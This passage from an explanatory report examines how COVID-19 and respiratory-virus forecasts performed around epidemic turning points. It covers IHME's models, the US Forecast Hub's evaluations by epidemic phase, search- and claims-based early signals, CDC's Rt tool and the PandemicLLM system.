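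A model that extends the recent trend fails differently. In the example above, holding growth at 0.20 gives 406 deaths a day after one week, against 317 from the bell curve. After four weeks it gives about 27,000, against 537. Nobody should extrapolate that far, and even a short extrapolation will miss a peak until growth starts to slow. But the method doesn't assume when the peak will come, and new data soon correct the trend. Castle, Doornik and Hendry published extrapolations of this general kind in *COVID-19 short-term forecasts Deaths 2020-05-04* (2020) and warned that successful mitigation would invalidate them. IHME's forecasts, by contrast, depended on mitigation succeeding.

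The same fault appeared in Mexico later that year. *Transmission dynamics and forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic in Mexico, March-December 2020* reports 13 successive forecasts from two growth curves that allow only one peak. Both curves kept predicting a sustained decline even after daily deaths had levelled off.

### Forecast and actual deaths

The forecast total for the United States changed repeatedly. IHME's papers and statements, KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* and International Business Times give these figures:

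| Forecast | US deaths by about the start of August | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,114 | 38,242–162,106 |
| Week of 13 April | about 68,000 | 30,188–175,965 |
| Paper with data to mid-April | 60,308 | 34,063–140,381 |
| End of April | 72,433 | |
| 4 May, revised model | 134,475 | 95,092–242,890 |
| 10 May, revised model | 137,184 | 102,783–223,489 |

The forecast peak date held up fairly well. IHME's mid-April paper still put the national peak on 15 April, though with almost 3,500 deaths that day. The forecast failed on the decline in deaths. According to a Reuters report republished by the World Economic Forum (2020), the country had already recorded 68,762 deaths by early May, more than the mid-April paper had forecast for the end of July. By the end of May the toll was 107,000, as Schroeder notes, which means roughly 1,400 people died each day over most of the month. The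 first release had forecast fewer than 10 deaths a day by the first week of June. At the end of July the toll was over 150,000, above the upper end of the mid-April interval.

### Next-day deaths outside the intervals

The model's forecasts were also poor one day ahead, when the shape of the decline hardly matters. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared its forecasts for each state with the daily deaths counted by Johns Hopkins University. Between 30 March and 2 April, actual deaths fell outside the next-day 95% intervals in 51% to 76% of states, compared with the expected 5% or so.

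The forecasts erred in both directions. On 30 March, deaths were below the forecast interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%. The next day, they were below it in 16% and above it in 51%. Forecasts also did not reliably improve as the date approached. For 1 April, deaths fell within the interval in 43% of states when forecast three days ahead, 37% two days ahead and 24% one day ahead.

Some of this must reflect irregular reporting, since states do not record deaths evenly through the week, and a good interval would allow for that. The initial intervals accounted for uncertainty about the curve's parameters but not about its bell shape. From 5 April, IHME calculated them from the model's errors in predicting deaths withheld from the fit. Next-day coverage then rose to between 74% and 100% on the April dates that Marchant and colleagues checked.

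They attributed the improvement to wider intervals, since the central forecasts were no more accurate than before. From 17 to 30 April, the model predicted too few deaths in the typical state. The wider intervals did correct for the overconfidence of March, even if they made the forecasts less useful for planning. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) also derived its intervals from past performance, so they widen once the model starts to fail. For each county, it used the largest relative error of the previous five days.

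### IHME's defence

Critics also objected to how much the forecasts moved. Jewell and colleagues noted that the forecast for New York rose from 10,243 deaths on 27 March to 15,546 three days later. Theo Vos of IHME said in an article carried by KQED that such changes were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". He was right about New York, where the first interval ran from 5,167 to 26,444 deaths. But a hospital could hardly plan for both ends of that range, and most public attention went to the central figure.

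Schroeder defends the model on different grounds. The heading on IHME's website read "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Full distancing meant stay-at-home orders, closed schools and non-essential businesses, and severe limits on travel. Much of the country never imposed all of these measures. On his reading, the April figure of about 60,000 deaths was a conditional projection of a best case, so the actual toll cannot refute it. If the projection was right, the failure to impose full distancing led to about 47,000 additional deaths by the end of May. On this reading, the White House also misused the model when it cited the results to support a much shorter extension of distancing than IHME had assumed.

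This is a fair reading of the heading, but IHME did not consistently present the model that way. Schroeder himself quotes its director, Christopher Murray, as saying "We were willing to make a forecast", and the website described the model as a tool to help hospitals prepare for the coming weeks. To prepare, a hospital needs to know how many patients will arrive under the policies its state actually adopts.

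The missing restrictions also cannot explain all of the error. In its 4 May statement, IHME (2020) raised its forecast for Italy by 13% and for Spain by 10%, although both countries had imposed strict national lockdowns. The forecast for the United Kingdom rose by 50%. IHME had not yet applied its revised model to Europe, so these increases did not come from adding transmission to the model. They suggest that deaths were falling more slowly than the curve allowed, even under strict lockdowns.

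### The change to a transmission model

For the United States, the 4 May release combined the curve fit with a compartmental SEIR model. Its inputs included mobility, population density, testing and temperature, and it could predict a resurgence if states relaxed their restrictions. The forecast death total for early August nearly doubled, from 72,433 to 134,475. IHME attributed the increase partly to changes in the death model and partly to the new treatment of mobility and policy, in update notes reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington's Institute* (2020). On 29 May IHME replaced the bell curve with a flexible curve relating cumulative deaths to cumulative cases, which it used as input to the SEIR model.

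The 4 May forecast was still too low, but its interval contained the eventual toll. The revised model looked worse on next-day forecasts. Marchant and colleagues found that its intervals contained the outcome in only 45% of states on 2 May, and that it generally predicted too many deaths. This is weak evidence against the revision, because they could check only four days. The first three were Saturday to Monday, when reported deaths tend to be low. Coverage was lowest on the Monday, at 23%, and rose to 55% on the Tuesday.

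Longer evaluations were more favourable to IHME. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared seven models that covered several countries and had public archives of past forecasts. For forecasts made in October 2020, IHME's median error in cumulative deaths was 9.4% after six weeks and 24.6% after twelve, the second lowest in both cases. The evaluators were members of IHME's forecasting team, though they published their data and code. Using cumulative deaths also makes percentage errors smaller, because the total includes everyone who had died before the forecast began.

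It is less clear that the change improved predictions of when peaks would occur. Across all the models, the median error in the peak date was 8 days for forecasts made about one week before the peak and 29 days for those made eight weeks before. The models tended to predict peaks about a week too early. In a 2020 preprint of the study, Friedman and colleagues scored the original curve-fitting model separately. Its error at eight weeks was 27 days, the same as the best of the other models, while the worst had an error of 54 days.

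On this measure, the bell curve was no worse than models that simulated transmission, but the comparison included only places where deaths had peaked. This favors a model that always predicts a peak, because it isn't penalized for predicting one where deaths continue to rise. The later IHME model had a clearer advantage because it could forecast renewed growth. It included seasonal effects, and Friedman and colleagues report that models with explicit seasonality predicted large increases in deaths for the northern winter of 2020–21, while many without it predicted flat or falling deaths.

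## United States, 2020–2021: weekly case forecasts from 24 teams

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub allows a broader test than IHME's record alone, because from July 2020 it also collected weekly case forecasts from dozens of teams. Infections appear in case counts sooner than in deaths, so good case forecasts would have given officials the earliest warning of a wave. Lopez and colleagues found that, at state level, most models scored worse than the persistence baseline, which repeats the latest weekly count.

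### Millions of forecasts, few waves

Teams predicted the number of new cases in each of the next four weeks for the country, states and territories, and counties. Between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million forecasts. Lopez and colleagues kept the 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams that supplied every required quantile, covered at least 50 states and territories or 75% of counties, and took part in at least half of the weeks.

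There is less evidence here than the total number of forecasts suggests. About 97% of the forecasts were for counties, with about 280,000 for states and territories and 5,000 for the country. Cases in neighbouring places also tend to rise and fall together, and Béchade and colleagues raise this objection to evaluations of the hub's data in general. The whole period contained only a handful of national waves.

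The baseline never predicts a change, so beating it should be easy when cases are moving fast. Yet only 7 of 22 models beat it on WIS for states and territories, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. (The paper's abstract says that most forecasts outperformed the baseline, which is hard to square with these figures.)

The hub's median ensemble was one of six models that beat the baseline at both levels. Only the ensemble and LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models, did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory. From February 2021 the hub ran a second ensemble that gave more weight to models with good records, but it did no better than the plain median.

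Overconfidence explains much of the poor performance. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level, and one model's 95% intervals contained only 23%. When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most teams despite its flat central forecast, because its wider intervals contained more of the outcomes. Most models also did worse, relative to the baseline, in small counties than in large ones. Chance has a larger effect where there are few cases, but local forecasts are the ones local officials most need.

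### Rising, peak, falling and low weeks

To find out when the errors occurred, Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state using published estimates of $R_t$. A week counted as rising if $R_t$ had a 90% probability of being above 1, and as falling if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between a rise and a fall formed a peak, and weeks between a fall and a rise formed a low. They counted an uncertain stretch between two rises as part of the rise, and one between two falls as part of the fall.

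These labels apply to the week a team was predicting, so teams often forecast a peak week while cases were still climbing. Lopez and colleagues then estimated how each model's WIS varied with the phase, after adjusting for the horizon and case counts.

Most models did worst in rising weeks and second worst in falling weeks. They did better in peak weeks, but counts change little around a peak, so even a flat forecast does fairly well there, and doing better doesn't show that a model foresaw the peak. Each model was also compared with the baseline's average across all four phases, so it could look good at peaks without beating a persistence forecast there. The ensemble and LNQ-ens1 beat the baseline in all four phases.

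Lopez and colleagues classed a forecast as predicting an increase if its entire central 50% interval lay above the latest count, which implies at least a 75% chance of a rise. Teams predicted increases more often for peak weeks than for rising weeks, and they often predicted further declines for weeks in which the decline had already ended. The most common forecast overall was stable or uncertain, and only a minority of forecasts for rising weeks predicted an increase.

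Teams generally predicted too few cases in rising weeks and too many in falling weeks. At the peak, most still predicted too few and several predicted too many, but the overestimates came mainly after the peak. Teams did predict further increases, but a forecast made three weeks before a peak can correctly anticipate a rise and still underestimate how high cases will go.

### Winter 2020, Delta and Omicron

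In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the state and territory outcomes even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta variant spread in summer 2021 and as Omicron spread that December. In many of these weeks, the ensemble predicted a possible or probable increase, but a much slower one than occurred.

The forecasts CDC published during the winter wave gave officials little to act on. The mid-December edition of CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) predicted that cases over the next four weeks would fall in 9 states and territories and rise in 7, and listed the rest as uncertain or stable. The edition published two weeks later gave a range of 820,000 to 2,000,000 national cases for the week ending 23 January 2021. It predicted declines in 10 places and listed none where cases were likely to rise.

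The national ensemble then missed the speed of the decline in January 2021 and the Omicron surge in December 2021. Both times, its 95% intervals contained the outcome only at the one-week horizon. State forecasts did even worse during Omicron. The last ensemble that CDC published had the highest WIS of the whole period. The size of the wave may explain part of that score, but cases in most places also fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

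Faulty data do not seem to explain the pattern. Lopez and colleagues repeated the analysis without the weeks whose counts health departments had later revised, and again without the roughly 3% of weeks that contained outliers. The results barely changed either time.

### Mechanistic, statistical and combined models

Lopez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether mechanistic or statistical models handled these waves better, because teams described their methods only briefly and often changed them. The six models that beat the baseline at both levels included the hub ensemble, LNQ-ens1 and CU-select, a transmission model from Columbia University. CU-select was one of three models that assumed people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. The other two did not beat the baseline at both levels, so the assumption was evidently not enough on its own.

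LNQ-ens1 had the best record by most measures, and its intervals had close to the right coverage in every phase. Its team set the weights of the three components by hand each week, based on how well each component had performed the week before. The team stopped submitting in June 2021, so the model made no forecasts for the Delta or Omicron waves. Several other combined models did worse, so combining models cannot fully explain its success.

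*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* compared model types more directly, using 181,851 forecasts of cases and deaths in Europe from 47 models between March 2021 and March 2023. The raw scores differed between types, but little systematic difference remained between mechanistic, statistical and mixed models once the analysis adjusted for the country, the horizon and the state of the epidemic. Models built for a single country did slightly better than those covering several, but the evidence for this was weak.

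That study compared average performance, so one type could still have had an advantage around turning points. Simulated outbreaks by Béchade and colleagues weakly suggest this. An autoregression that combined hospital, infection and mobility data had an average rank of 2.6 among 14 models when the reproduction number was between 1.2 and 3. When it was between 0.5 and 0.8, the autoregression's average rank worsened to 6.3, and six other models did better. The mechanistic model driven by mobility data showed roughly the opposite pattern.

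This suggests that an autoregression is a good choice while an epidemic is growing and a worse one while it is shrinking. It does not show which type of model better predicts the switch between the two, and the autoregression relied on daily data that real forecasters rarely have. For the real US case forecasts, there is no good evidence that either type did better near turning points.

### Why autoregression overshoots a peak

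Suppose that a state reports 1,000 cases one week and 1,400 the next. A simple autoregression on the logarithm of the counts predicts

$$\ln y_{t+1} = \ln y_t + \phi\,(\ln y_t - \ln y_{t-1})$$

where $\phi$ is the share of the latest growth that carries over into the next week. If $\phi$ is 0, the forecast is persistence. If $\phi$ is 1, growth continues at the same rate, and the forecast is $1{,}400 \times 1.4 = 1{,}960$. The table compares the errors if cases turn down to 1,300 and if they keep growing at the same rate.

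| Forecast | Predicted cases | Error if the count is 1,300 | Error if the count is 1,960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence ($\phi = 0$) | 1,400 | 100 | 560 |
| Half the growth continues ($\phi = 0.5$) | 1,657 | 357 | 303 |
| Constant growth ($\phi = 1$) | 1,960 | 660 | 0 |

The constant-growth forecast's error is 560 cases larger than persistence's if cases turn down, and 560 smaller if they keep growing. If these are the only two outcomes, constant growth has the smaller expected error whenever continued growth is more likely than a downturn. In a wave that rises for eight weeks and then turns, it is the better forecast for every week except the one when cases turn down.

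Estimates of $\phi$ from past data are usually positive, because growth in one week tends to carry over into the next. A positive $\phi$ improves the average forecast but causes the overshoot at the peak. A smaller $\phi$ reduces the overshoot but makes the model slower to follow a rise, and the hub's teams already did worst in rising weeks.

A forecast that assumes constant growth reaches about 5,400 cases at four weeks. An SIR model with constant transmission overshoots similarly unless much of the population is already immune. More flexible statistical models could learn that waves tend to slow before they peak, but in 2020 they had very few past waves to learn from.

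### How a median ensemble can miss a turn

Suppose that 1,400 cases are reported one week, and a median ensemble has nine members forecasting the next week's count. Three predict a fall, to 1,200, 1,250 and 1,300. The other six predict a rise, to 1,700, 1,750, 1,800, 1,850, 1,900 and 1,960. The median is 1,750. If cases fall to 1,300, the ensemble is 450 too high, although a third of its members were within 100 of the outcome. The median would still have been 1,750 if those three had all predicted 500.

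The ensemble's intervals don't show the disagreement either. Suppose the six models each give a 5% chance of a fall and the other three each give 90%. The ensemble takes the median at every quantile level, so it also gives a 5% chance. Averaging the nine probabilities would have given 33%, which might have led a hospital to prepare for both possibilities.

Hubs accept this weakness because an outlying forecast is more often a mistake than an early warning. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For deaths one week ahead, averaging the members' quantiles gave 1.81 times the baseline's error, while taking the median gave 0.61 times. For cases, the two methods were about equal at one week, but at four weeks the average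 had 1.12 times the baseline's error and the median 0.78 times. The hub switched from the average to the median in July 2021 because a few extreme forecasts were making its intervals extremely wide.

When the outcome is higher than every model's forecast, the median ensemble's error is the median of the models' errors, so about half the models beat it. Something close to this happened with the hub's forecasts of deaths for the first week of December 2020, when the winter wave was building. Cramer and colleagues report that the ensemble got its worst four-week-ahead score of the study that week and that 15 of 26 individual models beat it, although none beat it over the whole study.

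Lopez and colleagues did not measure how often a minority of models predicted a turn that the ensemble missed, so it is unclear how much this hurt forecasts in practice. They suggest that ensembles could improve by accounting for the epidemic's phase. Adiga, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Phase-Informed Bayesian Ensemble Models Improve Performance of Covid-19 Forecasts* by weighting models differently in each phase. Their ensemble ranked third against the hub's models in one period of rapid growth and first in another.

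Béchade and colleagues tested a similar idea on simulated outbreaks. Their ensemble used the five models with the best record at the current reproduction number. It had the best average rank on WIS at every level of transmission except reproduction numbers between 1.2 and 3, where the plain median did better. A real forecaster would have to estimate the current reproduction number from delayed counts. That estimate is least certain around a turning point, so the ensemble could easily apply the weights for a phase that has just ended.

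### Why deaths were easier

Death forecasts had a much better record. In the study by Cramer and colleagues, 18 of 27 models beat the baseline for deaths, compared with 7 of 22 for cases in states and territories. The ensemble's 95% intervals for deaths also contained the observed value much more often on average.

The main reason is probably that people die some weeks after they test positive. Suppose that 1% of reported cases die three weeks later. If weekly cases are 1,000, 1,400 and 1,300, weekly deaths three weeks later will be 10, 14 and 13. A forecaster who has the case counts already knows that deaths will rise and then fall, and roughly when. Case forecasters have no equally clear early signal. All but four of the models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case data, and those four included the baseline and the ensemble.

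If cases provide the warning, they should help most at horizons close to the delay between a positive test and a death. Consistent with this, only 11 models had a lower average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, but 19 did four weeks ahead, even though every model's error grew with the horizon. *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern against a different benchmark, a simple time-series model of deaths. No team beat it one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks.

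Although case counts give advance notice of deaths, death forecasts were not reliable in every wave. In fast-moving waves in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. Death forecasts are also less useful than case forecasts for responding early, since the infections that cause next month's deaths have often already happened.

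### The same pattern in Europe

Sherratt and colleagues evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 European countries, from March 2021 to March 2022, which included both Delta and Omicron. The ensemble did well on average, scoring better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% for deaths. Its advantage over the baseline shrank with the horizon for cases but hardly changed for deaths:

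| Median relative WIS of the ensemble (baseline = 1) | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

For cases, the ensemble's intervals had about the right coverage one week ahead but were increasingly too narrow at longer horizons. Sherratt and colleagues note that an infected person typically infects others within a week. A case forecast more than two weeks ahead therefore covers several rounds of infection, and stays accurate only if transmission and testing remain stable. The delay from infection to death varies more, which smooths out sudden changes in deaths, and countries recorded deaths more consistently than cases.

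The European forecasts were also poor when trends changed, and the models differed widely in how well they handled new variants. But Sherratt and colleagues judged this by comparing forecasts and outcomes visually and did not score turning points separately, so their evidence is weaker than the American analysis by phase. They also excluded forecasts around data points that countries later revised by more than 5%, which makes the comparison cleaner but removes some of the difficulty forecasters faced at the time.

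Two studies of Germany and Poland found similar results. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which covers a period of tightening restrictions in late 2020, the ensemble had good coverage but did not clearly beat the individual models. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers January to April 2021, when restrictions were fairly stable. Many models beat the baseline up to four weeks ahead but had trouble predicting the March rebound caused by the more transmissible Alpha variant.

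### Why CDC stopped publishing case forecasts

Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include leaders of the US hub, found that the hub's death forecasts were reliable at all four horizons but that its case forecasts were not. On 6 September 2021, the hub limited its official case forecasts to two weeks ahead, and by the end of that month it had limited them to one week. It kept producing a four-week version, which Lopez and colleagues evaluated.

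In December 2021, CDC stopped posting case forecasts altogether. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom worked at CDC, attribute the decision to repeated periods of low coverage during surges. In its January 2022 notice *COVID-19 Forecasts*, the US health department (HHS) reported that too many outcomes had fallen outside the forecast intervals at all four horizons, and warned people not to use even the ensemble to decide whether or when a rapid change was coming.

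CDC continued to publish forecasts of hospital admissions until May 2024. It then paused them while the hub updated its infrastructure, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023). Lopez and colleagues still see some use for case forecasts if officials read them alongside hospital data, deaths and current estimates of $R_t$.

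## Search, survey and clinic data as early signals

Death forecasters could use reported cases to see a wave coming some weeks ahead. Case forecasters had no equivalent signal, which might explain why they did so much worse. Search and clinic data could have provided one, since people with COVID-19 often looked up their symptoms or saw a doctor before their positive test entered the official count. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, tested five such signals on US data from 2020. Most of them slightly improved case forecasts on average, but only one did so while cases were rising fast.

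### Five signals and one simple model

McDonald and colleagues started from an autoregression that predicts the case rate from its current value and its values one and two weeks earlier. They then built five more versions, each with one signal added at the same three points in time. Let $Y_t$ be the average daily number of new cases per 100,000 people over the week ending on day $t$, and let $X_t$ be the signal. The forecast for $a$ days ahead is

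$$Q_\tau(Y_{t+a}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j\, Y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j\, X_{t-7j}$$

where $Q_\tau$ is the quantile at level $\tau$. The plain autoregression leaves out the last sum, so any difference in accuracy comes from the signal. This is a harder test than correlation, because a signal can track cases closely without adding anything to what past cases already show.

The team made forecasts 7 to 21 days ahead, from 9 June to 31 December 2020, for 306 hospital referral regions (groups of counties that share major hospitals). They refitted the models every day on the latest three weeks of data from all regions together. The plain autoregression was a strong baseline, competitive with many of the top case models in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

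| Signal | Delay and revisions in 2020 | Average effect on forecasts | Effect when cases were rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of doctor visits with confirmed COVID-19 (insurance claims) | 3–5 days, then heavy revision | Among the largest gains at short horizons | No average gain |
| Share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms (same claims) | 3–5 days, then heavy revision | Almost none | No average gain, some very poor forecasts |
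| Share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms (other claims) | 3–5 days, then heavy revision | Among the largest gains at short horizons | No average gain, some very poor forecasts |
| Share of people who know someone ill nearby (Facebook survey) | 2 days, rarely revised | Moderate, and the largest at long horizons | No average gain |
| Google searches for loss of smell or taste | At least a week, not revised | Moderate | Average gain |

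The test was retrospective, but for four of the five signals the models used only the figures available on each forecast date. They could do this because the study's database, described in *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart and colleagues, 2021), can return a series as it stood on a given day. When McDonald and colleagues repeated the test with final figures, accuracy looked up to 10% better than in real time. The signals' ranking also changed. The two measures of visits for COVID-like symptoms did about equally well on final figures, but on the figures first published, one of them was no better than having no signal, apparently because later claims changed its early values more than the other's.

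### Gains when cases were flat or falling

All six models beat the hub's persistence baseline on average. The best model's WIS was about 20% lower than the baseline's, but the advantage shrank to about 10% at three weeks. Part of the advantage came from the autoregression. McDonald and colleagues call the signals' own contribution "modest". It almost disappeared when they replaced each signal with random draws from its own history, so the signals contributed real information.

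They then sorted the forecasts by whether cases were rising, falling or flat at the target date. Cases counted as rising if they were at least 25% higher than a week earlier, falling if they were more than 20% lower, and flat otherwise. Every model did worse when cases were rising, and the signals helped mainly when cases were flat or falling. Only the Google search signal beat the plain autoregression on average when cases were rising.

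That exception is weaker than it looks, because the Google series was also the only one the team did not test as first published. Google began releasing it in September 2020, always with a delay of at least a week. McDonald and colleagues used the final values as if they had been available immediately, reasoning that search data could be released without such a delay. A future system might manage that, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have had the data that early. The series was also missing for about two-thirds of regions on average, and the team filled the gaps with zeros.

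In a second test, the models had to predict hotspots, meaning regions where cases would grow by at least 25% in a week. About 27% of the region-days qualified. The signals again improved the predictions overall, but all three claims-based signals made them worse when cases were rising.

The overall average can hide such a failure. Suppose 27% of forecasts fall in rising periods, and the plain model's average WIS is 20 in those periods and 10 the rest of the time. Adding a signal that lowers WIS by 10% in flat and falling periods but raises it by 5% in rising ones would reduce the overall average from 12.7 to about 12.2. The average would improve by about 4%, even though the forecasts got worse in rising periods, when a hospital most needs them.

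The gains were also less clear for whole states than for hospital regions. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the signals help partly by averaging out noise, which matters more in small populations. This would also fit the results by phase, because a second noisy measurement of the current epidemic is useful while the trend holds but gives little warning of a change.

### Why a leading signal can fail at a turn

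A signal's lead is useful only if it is longer than the signal's delay. Suppose that doctor visits run seven days ahead of reported cases, that claims for those visits arrive four days late, and that case counts arrive one day late. The newest claims then correspond to cases three days from now, four days beyond the newest case count. In a two-week forecast, the other 11 days depend on extrapolation.

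Even those four days depend on incomplete figures. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) used the same five signals to estimate current infections and allowed a four-day lag for the claims data because insurers' figures change so much in the first days after a visit. A forecaster trying to spot a turn in the epidemic has to rely on these newest and least reliable values.

The signals' lead over cases also varies. McDonald and colleagues scored how closely each signal's recent movements matched later movements in cases, and found that the signals led cases more clearly when cases were flat or falling than when they were rising. They suggest this as a plausible explanation for the poor results in rising periods, but did not establish why the lead shrinks. Changes in testing may be one reason. Doctor visits give less warning if people start testing before they see a doctor, and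 more if laboratories fall behind. A model fitted to the past three weeks will treat either change as a change in the epidemic.

The link between a signal and infections can also change. Suppose infections grow by 40% in a week while a new variant makes loss of smell 30% less common among infected people. Searches for that symptom would fall slightly, since $1.4 \times 0.7 = 0.98$, and a forecast based on them would miss the wave. Heavy news coverage could have the opposite effect by prompting healthy people to search.

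The best search terms also differ between studies. *Web-based surveillance of respiratory infection outbreaks*, a retrospective study of three Italian regions, found that searches for "fever", "cough" and "sore throat" gave better warning of COVID-19 waves than searches for loss of smell or taste. Unusual search volumes gave early warning of more than 80% of waves in Lombardy, with about 20% false alarms. The method did worse in Sicily and Marche.

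Text about policies and variants can sometimes show why an indicator's link to infections has changed, which the numbers alone cannot. The language model PandemicLLM is based on this idea. Other researchers have used language models to predict the indicators themselves.

### Outbreak warnings in 2024–25

More recent results with search data are much better, although the problem is easier. Garrido-Garcia, Clemente and colleagues (2026), in *A real-time early warning system to anticipate respiratory disease outbreaks*, combined Google searches with surveillance data to predict when outbreaks would start and peak in each of the 50 US states. The system raises an alarm based on a vote among several algorithms. It also uses transfer learning, which applies what a model has learned from one dataset to another, often one with fewer examples. It covers influenza-like illness and hospital admissions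 for influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

The system ran in real time from August 2024 through the 2024–25 season, with these results:

| | Start of outbreak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Share detected | 98% | 97% |
| Average lead time | About 5 weeks | About 2 weeks |

More than 82% of the alarms were correct. These figures all come from the live season, so they are stronger evidence than a retrospective test such as McDonald and colleagues'. The team described the system that October, after the season had ended, in the preprint *A Prospective Real-time Early Warning System to Anticipate Onsets and Peaks* (2025).

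Two weeks' warning of a peak would be valuable to a hospital, and it compares well with the growth curve fitted to SARS in Toronto, which revealed turning points only days after they had happened. But influenza and RSV return almost every winter, so the system can largely assume that an outbreak will peak and mainly has to predict when. Garrido-Garcia and colleagues report that past seasons alone leave the timing uncertain by 10 to 20 weeks, and that their system narrows this to two to six weeks. It is much less clear that the same method would have worked for COVID-19 in 2020 or 2021, when waves began in summer as well as winter and forecasters had few earlier waves to learn from.

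The evidence also comes from a single season. The outbreaks are numerous, spanning fifty states and three measures, but they are not independent. The alarms concern timing, so they can't be compared directly with hub forecasts, which predict patient numbers and are scored with WIS. A hospital that knows a peak is two weeks away still has to estimate how many beds it will need.

### CDC's claim of earlier peaks

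In October 2026, local news outlets reported that CDC had launched a website to forecast respiratory viruses. According to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026), the tool identifies outbreak peaks earlier "than earlier approaches", by two to three weeks in states and up to a week and a half in communities. The article does not name those approaches. Halliburton's *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks* (2026) gave similar figures and linked to the tool, CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*.

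That web page dates from August 2024. CDC was already using it to show local COVID-19 trends in August 2026, when influenza and RSV estimates were paused until the new season. The October launch therefore seems mainly to have extended local estimates to influenza and RSV. Neither this page nor CDC's description of the method, *Behind the Model*, contains the figure of two to three weeks or a definition of "earlier".

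The tool estimates whether infections are growing now. Its data are daily emergency department visits. A statistical model first corrects the latest counts for visits that hospitals have yet to report, then forecasts visits for the next two weeks. CDC shifts these visits back by the average delay $u$ between infection and visit to approximate current infections, and calculates the effective reproduction number from the renewal equation:

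$$I_t \approx Y_{t+u}, \qquad R_t = \frac{I_t}{\sum_s \omega(s)\, I_{t-s}}$$

Here $Y$ is the number of visits, $I$ is the number of infections that lead to a visit, and $\omega(s)$ is the share of transmission that happens $s$ days after a person is infected. CDC's average delays add up to about 8.4 days for COVID-19 and 5.1 for influenza. An estimate of today's $R_t$ for COVID-19 therefore depends on visits more than a week in the future, which the model has to forecast from past visits. If that forecast misses a turning point, the estimate of $R_t$ will miss it too.

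The model shares data between areas linked by commuting, so a rise in a large city raises the estimate for smaller places nearby. This gives it early information that a forecast for a single place lacks. But it also assumes that epidemics follow a smooth path, which keeps the estimates stable but probably makes it slower to detect a sharp turn. CDC also warns that the estimates may be inaccurate for a while if a new variant changes how many infected people need emergency care.

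The published labels are not designed to pick out a peak either. CDC calls an epidemic "growing" when the probability that $R_t$ is above 1 exceeds 90%, "likely growing" from 75% to 90%, and "not changing" from 25% to 75%, with matching labels for decline. $R_t$ crosses 1 at a peak, so the label there will often be "not changing". An area can get this label either because infections are level or because the data are too uncertain to show a direction. In October 2026, Halliburton reported a growth probability for influenza of over 99% in Missouri but 58% in a group of counties in the middle of the state, which were therefore labeled "not changing".

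If "earlier approaches" means the method CDC used from 2022 to 2026, there is little published evidence for such a large gain. CDC reports only that the new method was at least as accurate as the old one at one week ahead in the 2024–25 season. If it means ordinary surveillance data, a 2024 evaluation of the old method with New Mexico's health department provides some support. CDC's handbook chapter on the subject, *Rt*, describes the trends as an early indicator of increases in transmission, which they showed before other surveillance data did. For decreases, it calls them a "confirmatory indicator", which is a much weaker claim about peaks than the one in the news reports.

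The second reading could roughly account for the figure. Influenza infections peak about five days before emergency visits do, and Garrido-Garcia and colleagues put the lag in current surveillance systems at one to two weeks, for a total of 12 to 19 days. If that reading is right, officials would learn of a peak two to three weeks sooner than they do from the usual reports, but only at about the time infections peaked.

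## PandemicLLM and its test across COVID-19 variants

A health agency's report that a new variant partly escapes immunity gives forecasters a reason to expect more hospital admissions before any counts rise. Models fitted to search or clinic data cannot use such a report. Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Duke and several other universities built PandemicLLM, a forecasting system based on a large language model, to make use of this kind of information. In *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested it on 19 months of data from all 50 US states and reported advantages over existing models. Their 2024 preprint describes an earlier 16-week test in which it beat every reference model on accuracy. When another team rebuilt the system and tested it on five successive variant periods, its accuracy fell from 64% under BA.2 to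 43% under BA.5.

### Policies and variants as text

In the preprint, Du and colleagues argue that statistical models struggle with short-term forecasts because they cannot easily combine different kinds of data in real time, respond to fast-changing policies or account for new variants, and because they present their results in a form that officials find hard to use. In their view, this is why forecasting models often failed to predict turning points in the pandemic.

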